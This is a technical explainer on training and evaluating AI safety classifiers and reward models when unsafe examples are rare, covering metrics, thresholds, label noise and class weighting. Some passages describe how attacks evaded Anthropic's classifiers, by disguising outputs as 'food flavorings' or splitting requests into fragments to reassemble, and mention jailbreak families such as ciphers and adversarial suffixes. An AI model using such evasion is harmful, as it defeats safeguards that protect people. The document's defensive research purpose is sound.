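# Training Safety Classifiers and Reward Models When Unsafe Examples Are Rare

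## What are safety labels, and why are unsafe examples so few?

Safety classifiers and reward models are machine-learning models that score the inputs and outputs of large language models. A safety classifier takes a prompt, a response or both and outputs a probability that the text is harmful. Researchers also call it a guard model, or a guardrail when a company places it around a deployed system. A reward model gives a response a numerical score for quality, which developers use to train a language model or to select the best of several responses. Both learn from conversations that people or other AI systems have labelled. Harmful examples usually make up a small part of those conversations, often a few percent and far less in live traffic. This shortage makes it harder to train the models and to measure how well they work.

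### Labelled examples and preference pairs

A company sets a threshold to decide when to act on a classifier's output. OpenAI's moderation service, which *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses to measure harm, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment and self-harm instructions. It also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category, based on a threshold that OpenAI does not disclose. Products handle flagged content differently. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that send flagged biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model, which the company calls a fallback.

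*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can illustrate the training data for both classifiers and reward models. A user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One language model declines and explains what the user can do when locked out of their own network, while another agrees and starts to list steps. A classifier's training set would pair the prompt with each response separately, labelling the refusal 0 for safe and the compliant answer 1 for harmful. A reward model's training set would hold both responses in one preference pair, in which an annotator has marked the refusal as better. Training with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores, then raises the refusal's score relative to the other's. The pair records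 only which response the annotator preferred, so it has the same form as a pair in which an annotator preferred the clearer of two harmless recipes.

### Prompt labels and response labels

The Wi-Fi question can also have its own label, "malicious", which stays the same whichever model answers it. Mishra and colleagues write this label as $y_p$ for a prompt $p$, and take it from the dataset that supplied the prompt. They give each combination of a prompt and a model $m$ a second label, $y$, which is 1 only if the model's response complies with a malicious intent.

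Some developers now focus on the response rather than the request. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes safety training that centres on the output instead of a yes-or-no classification of the user's intent, because a biology or cybersecurity question can have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one. But a response can mislead when it is judged without its prompt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that attackers got models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the output looked innocent to a classifier that had no access to the prompt. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that scores the whole exchange. OpenAI notes that signs of self-harm risk can also be scattered across many ordinary-looking messages, in which case annotators have to label the whole conversation.

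The corpus that Mishra and colleagues published in October 2026 shows most clearly how far the two labels diverge. They took 6,000 prompts from four public sources. AdvBench lists plainly harmful instructions, two other collections mix harmless prompts with prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions), and Chatbot Arena supplied ordinary user requests. Seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each answered every prompt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then labeled each response by whether it complied with a malicious intent. The team dropped 56 prompt-response pairs that received no clear label, leaving 41,944.

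About half of the prompts (53%) were labeled malicious, but the judge marked only 1,535 responses (3.66%) as harmful. The prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The harmful share also varied by model, from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.19% for Gemma 3 27B. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response, 159 did so from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven.

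Part of this gap arises because the datasets use "malicious" differently. In AdvBench it means a harmful instruction, while in the two injection collections it means an injection, which may not ask for anything dangerous. By the paper's counts, injections make up about five in six of the prompts labeled malicious. The gap would probably be narrower in a corpus of only direct harmful requests, and narrower still in one of strong jailbreaks. The 3.66% is best read as the rate for this mixture of prompts and these fairly small, non-frontier models.

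The label itself is also less solid than a 0 or a 1 suggests. Two people checked 1,050 of the pairs and agreed with each other on 92.57% of them, yet one marked 161 responses as harmful and the other 103. When most cases are safe, raw agreement can stay high while annotators differ by more than half on how many unsafe examples exist. (The judge marked 163 of the same pairs. A uniform draw from the corpus would contain about 38, so the checked sample must have been much richer in harmful cases than the whole.)

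### How rare unsafe cases are in live traffic

Research corpora start from prompts that somebody chose, while figures for traffic from actual users come from AI companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of distress. WinBuzzer (2026) and Fortune (2026) report Anthropic's figures for the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's own account of its newer classifiers also gives a refusal rate. These percentages aren't directly comparable because they count different things.

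| Published figure | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of messages | OpenAI | User messages with signs of suicidal ideation or intent |
| 0.01% of messages | OpenAI | User messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| 0.03% of messages | OpenAI | User messages with possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT |
| Under 5% of sessions | WinBuzzer | Fable 5 sessions with a fallback, false alarms included |
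| About 0.03% of traffic | Fortune | Traffic that Anthropic expected one Fable 5 restriction to affect |
| 0.05% of harmless queries | Anthropic | Harmless queries refused during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

None of these figures measures how often models give harmful responses. OpenAI's estimates come closest to a prevalence, the share of cases that are unsafe, but they measure distress in what users write. A person who mentions suicide is not attacking the model, and the model may respond well. The figures also depend on whether users or messages are counted. Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent appear in the conversations of 0.15% of weekly users, which is three times the share of messages in the table, even though the message figure also includes implicit signs. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in method can change the reported numbers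 significantly.

The share of sessions with a fallback depends heavily on which queries the company chooses to block. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, with no change in what users were asking. Refusal rates on harmless queries count only false alarms, but they hint indirectly at how common harmful queries are. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the newer system, gives the older system's refusal rate as 0.38% of production traffic, while Anthropic's summary gives 0.38% as the increase in refusals of harmless queries. Both descriptions can be correct only if nearly all traffic is harmless.

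Other published numbers cannot be converted into a prevalence. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but the company gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Claude's labels for its own conversations catch 78% of those that a heavier classifier flags. That figure measures a detector's performance and could occur with almost any amount of harm in the traffic.

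The most detailed count of unsafe examples came from an accident at Anthropic. For eleven months, the company's biological-weapons classifiers were switched off on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's responses. The gap covered about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic later ran a model over all the exchanges to look for high biological risk, and it flagged 1,197, about nine in a million. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse, only a handful of conversations with a possible dual use.

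The rate does not apply to other settings, because contractors differ from the public and biological weapons are one narrow kind of harm. The breakdown still helps show where unsafe examples come from. Ordinary users rarely ask for the worst things, and a well-trained model mostly refuses when they do, so there are few harmful responses to collect. Nearly everything the search found here came from people paid to test the system, so a training set gathered this way would reflect their habits.

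### How a dataset acquires its unsafe share

Because raw rates are this low, researchers seldom use conversations in their natural proportions. To build a guard model that handles Taiwanese slang, politics and mixed Mandarin and Hokkien, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, started with 21,012 unique prompts from the logs of a Taiwanese chat assistant. They used automatic toxicity scores to narrow these to 930, and annotators found 48 unsafe prompts among them. That is 0.23% of the original prompts, but the true share could be higher because nobody labelled the prompts that the automatic screen removed.

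Forty-eight unsafe examples are too few to train on, so Chu and colleagues added 621 unsafe posts from a public forum and 633 prompts that a language model had written as unsafe variants of safe ones and that annotators had confirmed were unsafe. With 16,832 safe prompts, the full set has 18,134 prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe. They describe this share as natural because it resembles the one in ToxicChat, an earlier dataset of conversations between users and an AI system. However, it results from the examples they added and is roughly thirty times the share they confirmed in the chat log. They used the set to fine-tune Llama Guard 3 8B, an existing guard model, which means they continued its training on this smaller, more specialised dataset.

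Test sets differ even more from live traffic. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models refuse, uses 440 unsafe instructions and no safe ones. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, compares two classifiers on 464 harmful and 100 benign prompts. About half of Mishra and colleagues' prompts are labeled malicious, as is common in tests that compare detectors. Such mixes make sense because a test drawn from traffic with one unsafe case in a thousand would need a million conversations to contain a thousand unsafe ones. OpenAI likewise fills its Production Benchmarks with cases that its existing models handled badly, and states that the resulting error rates do not represent average production traffic.

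A mix like this understates the problem of false alarms, because unsafe cases are much rarer in deployment. One classifier in *MultiTurnPSB* missed 5.4% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 45% of the benign ones. On the test set, that comes to 45 false alarms and about 439 correct ones. In a thousand conversations with a single unsafe case, the same classifier would raise about 450 false alarms and at most one correct one.

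### Three conditions under one name

People use "imbalance" to mean several things. A dataset can hold few unsafe examples overall. Its unsafe examples can also come overwhelmingly from a few attack families. An attack family is a group of jailbreak prompts that share one technique, such as role-play or writing the request in a cipher, and a jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards to obtain harmful output. Finally, the mix of cases can change after training, so that the test distribution (the cases a model meets in evaluation or use) no longer matches the training distribution (the cases it learned from). Each of these problems can occur without the others, and they call for different remedies.

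Label imbalance, the overall shortage of unsafe examples, is the easiest problem to see. The corpus of Mishra and colleagues contains 1,535 harmful pairs and 40,409 safe ones. The harmful pairs are also less varied than their count suggests, because they come from only 509 prompts, with about three responses to each.

Adding more unsafe examples does not by itself even out the attack families. Most datasets do not record each example's family, so the evidence is indirect and concerns sources and topics. One injection collection supplied 1,683 of the 2,204 training prompts that Mishra and colleagues list as malicious. In *TWGuard*, 621 of the 669 unsafe prompts that annotators found came from a single forum, and the team generated extra examples partly to make the unsafe class less dependent on that forum. Topics are also uneven. Xie and colleagues sorted ten earlier safety datasets into 44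 topics and found fraud represented about three times as much as self-harm. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on safety training, more than half of the safety-related prompts fall into one category, "Illicit".

However, prompts vary in technique as well as topic. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts about fraud and self-harm could still consist entirely of blunt commands, as AdvBench does. SORRY-Bench varies both by taking ten instructions on each topic and rewriting them all in 20 ways, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages. A classifier trained only on blunt commands could score well on average but fail on most of those rewrites.

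The mix changes after training because attackers respond to defences. When Anthropic tested its first generation of classifiers further, two broad classes of attack still got through. One disguised the output, as with the "food flavorings". The other split a harmful request into harmless-looking fragments, such as functions scattered through code, and told the model to reassemble them. An ordinary split into training and test data does not reproduce this change. Mishra and colleagues made sure that no prompt appears in both parts of their corpus, but both parts draw on the same four sources and have almost equal harmful rates (3.68% and 3.56%). A good score on that test set is evidence that a classifier can learn from few unsafe examples, but only weak evidence about how it would handle an attack family missing from all four sources. Giving unsafe examples more weight in training would not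 help with such a family, because the training data contain no examples of it.

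## How is a detector judged when unsafe cases are rare?

Nearly every measure of a detector comes from four counts. Suppose a safety classifier scores 10,000 conversations, 3% of them unsafe, and flags those that score above a threshold. At that threshold, it flags 90% of the unsafe conversations and 1% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 270 | 30 | 300 |
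| Safe | 97 | 9,603 | 9,700 |
| Total | 367 | 9,633 | 10,000 |

- Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the detector flags: 270 / 300 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags: 97 / 9,700 = 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe: 270 / 367 = 74%.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right: 9,873 / 10,000 = 98.7%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either of them is low. Here it is 0.81.

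Now keep the same detector and threshold but let only 0.1% of the conversations be unsafe. Of the 10 unsafe conversations it flags 9, and of the 9,990 safe ones it flags about 100. Precision drops to about 8% and F1 to 0.15. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, because each describes only one class. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

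At least half of a detector's flags will be correct only if its false-positive rate is no higher than roughly prevalence times recall. At 0.1% prevalence and 90% recall, that limit is about 0.09%, or one false alarm per 1,100 safe conversations.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) applies this formula to classifiers that read records of an AI agent's tool calls and look for signs that an attacker has taken control. In the eleven earlier evaluations the paper reviews, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors had 77% recall and a 19% false-positive rate. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each attack it caught.

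The kind of safe case matters about as much. That detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% prevalence, precision would be 11.7% if all the safe sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Companies rarely know their exact prevalence, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible values.

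### Why accuracy and AUROC can look excellent

When unsafe cases are rare, accuracy depends mostly on the safe ones. The detector above is 98.7% accurate at 3% prevalence and 99.0% accurate at 0.1% prevalence, even though most of its flags are wrong at 0.1%. A detector that never flagged anything would be 97% and 99.9% accurate. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) benchmarks guardrails and includes a baseline that relies on refusals by the language model Vicuna 13B. This baseline has an accuracy of 89.6%, a recall of 45.7% and a precision of 15.9%. If all three figures describe the same pool of prompts, about 3.5% of the pool was unsafe, and flagging nothing would have been about 96.5% accurate.

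AUROC is the chance that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one. It equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Recall never falls as the threshold loosens, so any detector that reaches 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate has an AUROC of at least 0.89. This is true however rare unsafe cases are, because neither recall nor the false-positive rate depends on prevalence. The detector with 7.6% precision in the study by Abbasi and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.879.

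AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a language model's internal activations. The clearest example is MTK, which compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with the paths of known harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama 3 8B, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one attack family, in which the attacker appends a suffix designed to defeat refusals. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it caught only 0.2% of those attacks, because they scored higher than most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. On Llama 2 7B, recall for the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. A company that could tolerate only the lower rate would miss 89% of those attacks, which the AUROC of 0.942 doesn't show.

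### What AUPRC adds, and why it does not travel

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds, and AUPRC is the area under it. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues for using the curve on imbalanced data because it directly shows what fraction of flags are correct. A random scorer has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but its expected AUPRC is about equal to the prevalence, so the AUPRC baseline is about 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.03 on one with 3% unsafe cases.

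This makes it misleading to compare AUPRC values from different datasets. Abbasi and colleagues recomputed AUPRC for the same detectors at several prevalences. Their logistic regression scored 0.156 with 1% attacks, 0.232 with 2% and 0.523 with 10%. A neural network that reads the tool calls in order scored higher at every prevalence, with 0.265, 0.382 and 0.699. Someone who saw the network's 0.382 at 2% in one paper and the regression's 0.523 at 10% in another could wrongly conclude that the regression was the better detector.

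Even on a single dataset, rarity alone is not a reason to prefer AUPRC. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived a pair of formulas that show where the two differ. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly drawn unsafe case, $F(t)$ the false-positive rate with the threshold at $t$, and $q(t)$ the share of all cases that score above $t$. Then

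$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[F(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{q(t)}\right].$$

Dividing by $q(t)$ gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking. Suppose a safe case ranks just above an unsafe one. Swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a system that acts only on its highest scores. If the main worry is missing unsafe cases, the mistakes to fix are further down the ranking, however rare those cases are.

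McDermott and colleagues also found that optimising for AUPRC can favour groups where positives are more common. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, and repeatedly made whichever small change to the ranking most improved overall AUPRC. The ranking improved in the 5% group, but in the more realistic version of the simulation it got worse in the 1% group. Choosing changes by AUROC improved the ranking in both. A developer who selected guard models by AUPRC might similarly favour topics or languages where harmful requests are common, but nobody in these studies tested that on safety data.

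### Choosing a threshold

A detector in use needs one threshold. The main ways to choose it are to weigh the harm of misses against that of false positives, set a limit on false positives, or take the threshold with the highest F1. The example below compares two thresholds for the same detector by their weighted errors per 10,000 conversations, counting each missed unsafe case as 20 false positives.

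| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 at 3% unsafe | F1 at 0.1% unsafe | Cost at 3% | Cost at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.15 | 697 | 120 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.05% | 0.74 | 0.57 | 2,405 | 85 |

By either F1 or cost, the lenient threshold is better when 3% of cases are unsafe, and the strict one is better when 0.1% are. A developer who tuned the detector at 3% and deployed it at 0.1% would therefore choose the worse threshold, even if they made no mistake in tuning.

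If the scores are true probabilities, expected cost is lowest when a case is flagged whenever its probability of being unsafe exceeds $C_f / (C_f + C_m)$, where $C_f$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_m$ is the cost of a miss. If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The probabilities have to be right for live traffic, so scores from a model trained on an artificially balanced sample need correcting first. The costs also depend on what a flag triggers. Anthropic runs a lightweight classifier on every exchange and sends flagged exchanges to a more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so that stage can have a higher false-positive rate.

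Some developers don't weigh missed cases against false alarms, and simply set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1% of a sample of safe conversations. This requires no estimate of prevalence, but the safe sample has to resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, and then applied them to prompts from real users in ToxicChat. The detector MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on the language model. When the researchers reset the thresholds on real-user prompts, the rate fell to around 5%, but average recall over twelve attack families on Llama 2 also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0%, because much of the earlier recall had come from a threshold too low to be usable. A smaller bias arises when researchers set the threshold on the same safe cases they then report on. *Passing the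 Test You Trained On* (2026) does this for its recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and notes that doing so favours the detectors.

A deployed detector may need a false-positive rate far below 5%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's older classifiers were hard to deploy because of their computing requirements and their refusal rate, even though that rate was only 0.38% on live traffic. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) report in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* that Meta's Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in a test set separate from its training data, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%. That is about ten times as high as 0.38%, though it was measured on a test set rather than live traffic.

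Choosing the threshold with the best F1 is convenient, but it ties the threshold to the prevalence of unsafe cases in the tuning data. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, tuned thresholds this way. Its best detector ranked the test cases almost perfectly, with an AUPRC of 0.9985, and had a precision of 89% with one injection for every nine harmless inputs. The same threshold gives a precision of 7% with one injection for every 999 harmless inputs.

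Another common rule, the Youden index, picks the threshold with the largest gap between recall and the false-positive rate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. The rule weights errors in a way few developers would choose, treating one miss as being as bad as 32 false alarms at 3% prevalence and 999 at 0.1%.

A developer can evaluate a detector at a realistic prevalence and still keep all the scarce unsafe examples by weighting the two classes with the precision formula. Abbasi and colleagues had earlier discarded attacks to reach each target prevalence, and at 2% this made the uncertainty interval for one detector's AUPRC about two and a half times as wide.

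### How much can a few positives show?

Mishra and colleagues' test set has 6,998 prompt-response pairs, but only about 249 are harmful, and recall depends on those alone. Their best classifier, a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, had a recall of 87.6%. If the 249 cases were independent, the 95% interval would be about four percentage points each way. Many of the pairs share a prompt, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The classifier's AUPRC was 0.885, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.93. The other four classifiers scored between 0.646 and 0.706 with overlapping intervals, so Mishra and colleagues sensibly don't rank them.

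Splitting the unsafe cases by attack family leaves even fewer cases for each estimate. Suppose a test has 30 cases from one family and the detector catches all of them. If its true miss rate were $m$, the chance of this would be $(1-m)^{30}$, which falls to 5% when $m$ is 9.5%. So a perfect score on 30 cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing about one attack in ten. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. One of the families in the test by Tehabsim and colleagues has only 19 prompts. MTK caught 14 of them on Llama 2, a recall of 74% with an interval from roughly 51% to 88%. These intervals account only for chance in drawing prompts from a known family, not for the risk that a new family appears.

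Safe cases are plentiful, but an estimate of a very low false-positive rate still depends on only a few of them. For example, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on 200 safe prompts depends on the two highest scores. One detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues flagged none of 825 safe sessions, so its measured precision was 100%, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, its precision could be as low as 77% if 2% of sessions were attacks.

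### When the labels are wrong

If annotators label every unsafe case correctly in the 10,000 conversations with 3% unsafe, but mark 1% of the safe ones as unsafe, they add 97 wrong "unsafe" labels to 300 correct ones. About a quarter of the "unsafe" examples are then actually safe, and a perfect detector would appear to have 76% recall. The detector from the first table would appear to have 68% recall instead of 90% if its false alarms fall on different cases from the annotators' errors. If they fall on the same cases, as could happen when the detector learned from the same annotators, it would appear to have perfect precision and 92% recall. On a balanced test set, the same error rate would make only 1% of the "unsafe" labels wrong. In 10,000 conversations with 0.1% unsafe, it would produce 100 wrong "unsafe" labels alongside 10 correct ones.

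Fewer unsafe cases are mislabelled as benign, because there are few unsafe cases to mislabel, but these errors turn up among the apparent false alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines eight such alarms. One was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, which the dataset had labelled benign. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but reading a sample of false alarms is a quick way to check for mislabelled cases.

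Mishra and colleagues had two people check the Gemini judge's labels on 1,050 pairs. All three gave the same label to 948 pairs, or 90%, but the two people agreed much less about which pairs were harmful. Cohen's kappa was 0.825 between the judge and the first person, 0.667 between the judge and the second, and 0.664 between the two people. From the published counts, one can calculate that at least one person marked 171 pairs as harmful, and both marked only 93 of them. The judge marked 163 pairs as harmful, of which the first person confirmed 138 and the second 94. So 85% or 58% of the judge's harmful labels in this sample were right, depending on which person one trusts.

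Treating one person's labels as predictions of the other's gives an F1 of about 0.70. The fine-tuned Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.807 against the judge's labels on the test set. The two figures come from different mixes of cases, but when people disagree this much about the labels, a difference of a few F1 points between classifiers probably means little.

Research on jailbreaks has the same problem, since most of it relies on automated evaluators to decide whether an attack worked. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them against human labels on two datasets, using the same underlying language model for the five that need one. JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, did best on both datasets. On the first, with 400 responses, it had an accuracy of 92.3% and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed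 attacks as successes. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second, followed by HarmBench's trained classifier. The team behind JADES also built the first dataset, so JADES's lead on the second, built by a rival evaluator's developers, is stronger evidence.

That second dataset has 330 responses, 73 of which people judged to be successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's evaluator, which prompts a model for a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on it, compared with 78% for labeling every attack a failure. Its precision was only 64.7%, which means that about 30 of the roughly 85 responses it labeled as successful jailbreaks were not.

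Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 responses that HarmBench's method had marked as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard that required the harm to be actionable. Even with an agreed definition, these evaluators would be unreliable for labeling natural traffic. If 3% of responses were unsafe, a false-positive rate of 5.8% would produce 563 wrong "unsafe" labels per 10,000 responses, compared with at most 300 correct ones. Ordinary harmless conversations are probably easier to judge than failed jailbreaks, so the number of wrong labels may be much lower. But a team that used these evaluators to label a test set would still need people to check every response marked as unsafe.

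## What do class weights and resampling change?

Most safety classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The classifier computes a raw score $z$ for a conversation, called a logit, and converts it into a probability of harm, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $y = 1$ for an unsafe conversation and $y = 0$ for a safe one, the loss is

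$$\ell = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Its gradient with respect to $z$ is $p - y$, which determines how far and in which direction a training step moves the score. When $p = 0.5$, an unsafe example pushes the score up and a safe one pushes it down, both with a gradient of size 0.5.

In a training set with 9,700 safe conversations and 300 unsafe ones, an untrained classifier gives every conversation about a 50% probability of being unsafe. The safe examples push that probability down with a total gradient of about 4,850, while the unsafe ones push it up with about 150, so the model first learns to give everything a low probability. Once it gives every conversation 3%, the two totals are equal (9,700 × 0.03 = 291 and 300 × 0.97 = 291), so the safe majority dominates only the early steps of training.

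After that, the model has to learn which conversations are more than 3% likely to be unsafe. It has only 300 unsafe examples to learn from, and if each training step uses a random batch of 32 conversations, about 38% of the batches contain none of them.

### A misplaced threshold or a poor ranking

A classifier that labels nearly everything safe may still score unsafe conversations higher than safe ones. Unsafe conversations might score around 0.2 and safe ones around 0.01, with the threshold at 0.5. Lowering the threshold would then catch the unsafe conversations without retraining. But if the scores of safe and unsafe conversations overlap, no threshold will fully separate them, and only changing the model can help.

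Published results often leave it unclear whether class weights or resampling improved a model's ranking of examples or shifted its scores relative to a fixed threshold. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026), language models fine-tuned on a full, imbalanced dataset predicted the dominant class, "Low", for over 90% of test cases. Cutting the data to 111 examples per threat level substantially raised macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores. *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?* (2026) reports that a weighted loss raised the F1 of a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters from 0.73 to 0.83 on one dataset and from 0.46 to 0.63 on another. F1 depends on the labels a model outputs, so either a better ranking or a shift in scores can raise it. Tuning the threshold separately for each model before comparing them, or comparing their AUROC, would distinguish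 the two.

### Weights, duplicates and discarded examples

A class weight multiplies the loss of every example with a given label:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{y_i}\,\ell_i.$$

Class weights are usually inversely proportional to the number of examples in each class. With 9,700 safe examples and 300 unsafe ones, each unsafe example gets 9,700 / 300 = 32.3 times the weight of a safe one, so the two classes have equal total weight. Oversampling and undersampling produce the same balance by changing how often each example appears in training.

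| Method | Examples in one pass | Unsafe examples | Safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10,000 | Each seen once | Each seen once |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 10,000 | Each seen once, with weight 32.3 | Each seen once |
| Oversampling | 19,400 | Each seen about 32 times | Each seen once |
| Undersampling | 600 | Each seen once | 300 kept, 9,400 discarded |

Researchers don't use these names consistently. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) calls the three methods upweighting, upsampling and subsetting. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses "reweighting" for drawing the rarer class more often, which is oversampling in the table above.

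All three methods change what the model aims for in the same way. Suppose that a share $r$ of the conversations that look alike to the model are unsafe. Without weights, the loss is lowest when the model gives them a probability of $r$. If unsafe examples have $w$ times the weight of safe ones, it is lowest at

$$p = \frac{wr}{wr + 1 - r},$$

which means that the weight multiplies the odds of harm, $r/(1-r)$, by $w$. A group of conversations with a 3% risk now gets 50%, and one with a 22% risk gets 90%. The order stays the same. So for a very flexible model with unlimited data, class weights do nothing that moving the threshold wouldn't do.

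Real models have limited data and training time, and some have limited capacity. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to curved data. The line can't fit all the data well, and the weights affect where it fits badly. A simple classifier on top of a frozen language model can face the same kind of trade-off, so weights may improve how it ranks the cases that matter. A fully fine-tuned model with billions of parameters can usually fit all its training examples, so it faces less of this trade-off.

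### Equal on average, different in practice

Weighting and oversampling give the same average gradient, apart from a constant factor, but the gradient varies much more from step to step with weighting. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, derive the variance for two groups whose members each have the same gradient within their group. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the groups' shares of the data, $a_1$ and $a_2$ the shares the developer wants, $g_1$ and $g_2$ their gradients, and $\bar g$ the average after correction. For a single parameter,

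$$\text{Var}_{\text{resample}} = a_1g_1^2 + a_2g_2^2 - \bar g^2, \qquad \text{Var}_{\text{reweight}} = \frac{a_1^2}{f_1}g_1^2 + \frac{a_2^2}{f_2}g_2^2 - \bar g^2.$$

If 3% of examples are unsafe, the target mix is half unsafe and half safe, and the two classes have gradients of equal size in opposite directions, then the gradient variance is about 8.6 times as large with weighting as with resampling. With weighting, the model goes many steps without an update from an unsafe example and then gets a very large one.

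An and colleagues show in a one-parameter problem that weighting can make training settle on the wrong solution. The loss has two minima, one slightly better than the other, and the group that favours the better minimum is rare in the data. Training that started near the better minimum jumped to the worse one within a few steps with weighting, but stayed there with resampling. Their stability condition implies that a group making up 3% of the data would limit the learning rate to about 0.12 with weighting, compared with about 2 with resampling.

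It's unclear how much this matters for language models. The analysis covers plain stochastic gradient descent, while most developers fine-tune with Adam or AdamW, which adjust each parameter's step size according to the recent size of its gradients. LaBonte and colleagues used AdamW and found that weighting and oversampling behaved similarly. A developer who sees unstable training with large weights can reasonably try a lower learning rate, larger batches or balanced sampling.

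Oversampling carries a different risk: over three passes through the oversampled data, the model sees each of the 300 unsafe conversations about 97 times and may memorise their wording. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early and fairly small language model, to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, a dataset with about eight non-toxic comments for each toxic one. They split the comments into four groups, by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned an identity such as a religion or gender, and measured accuracy on the worst group. With either oversampling or weights, this accuracy collapsed during long training and ended no better than with no correction. They think the model overfitted to the smaller set of toxic comments. Weights don't create duplicates, but they push the model just as hard to fit those few examples.

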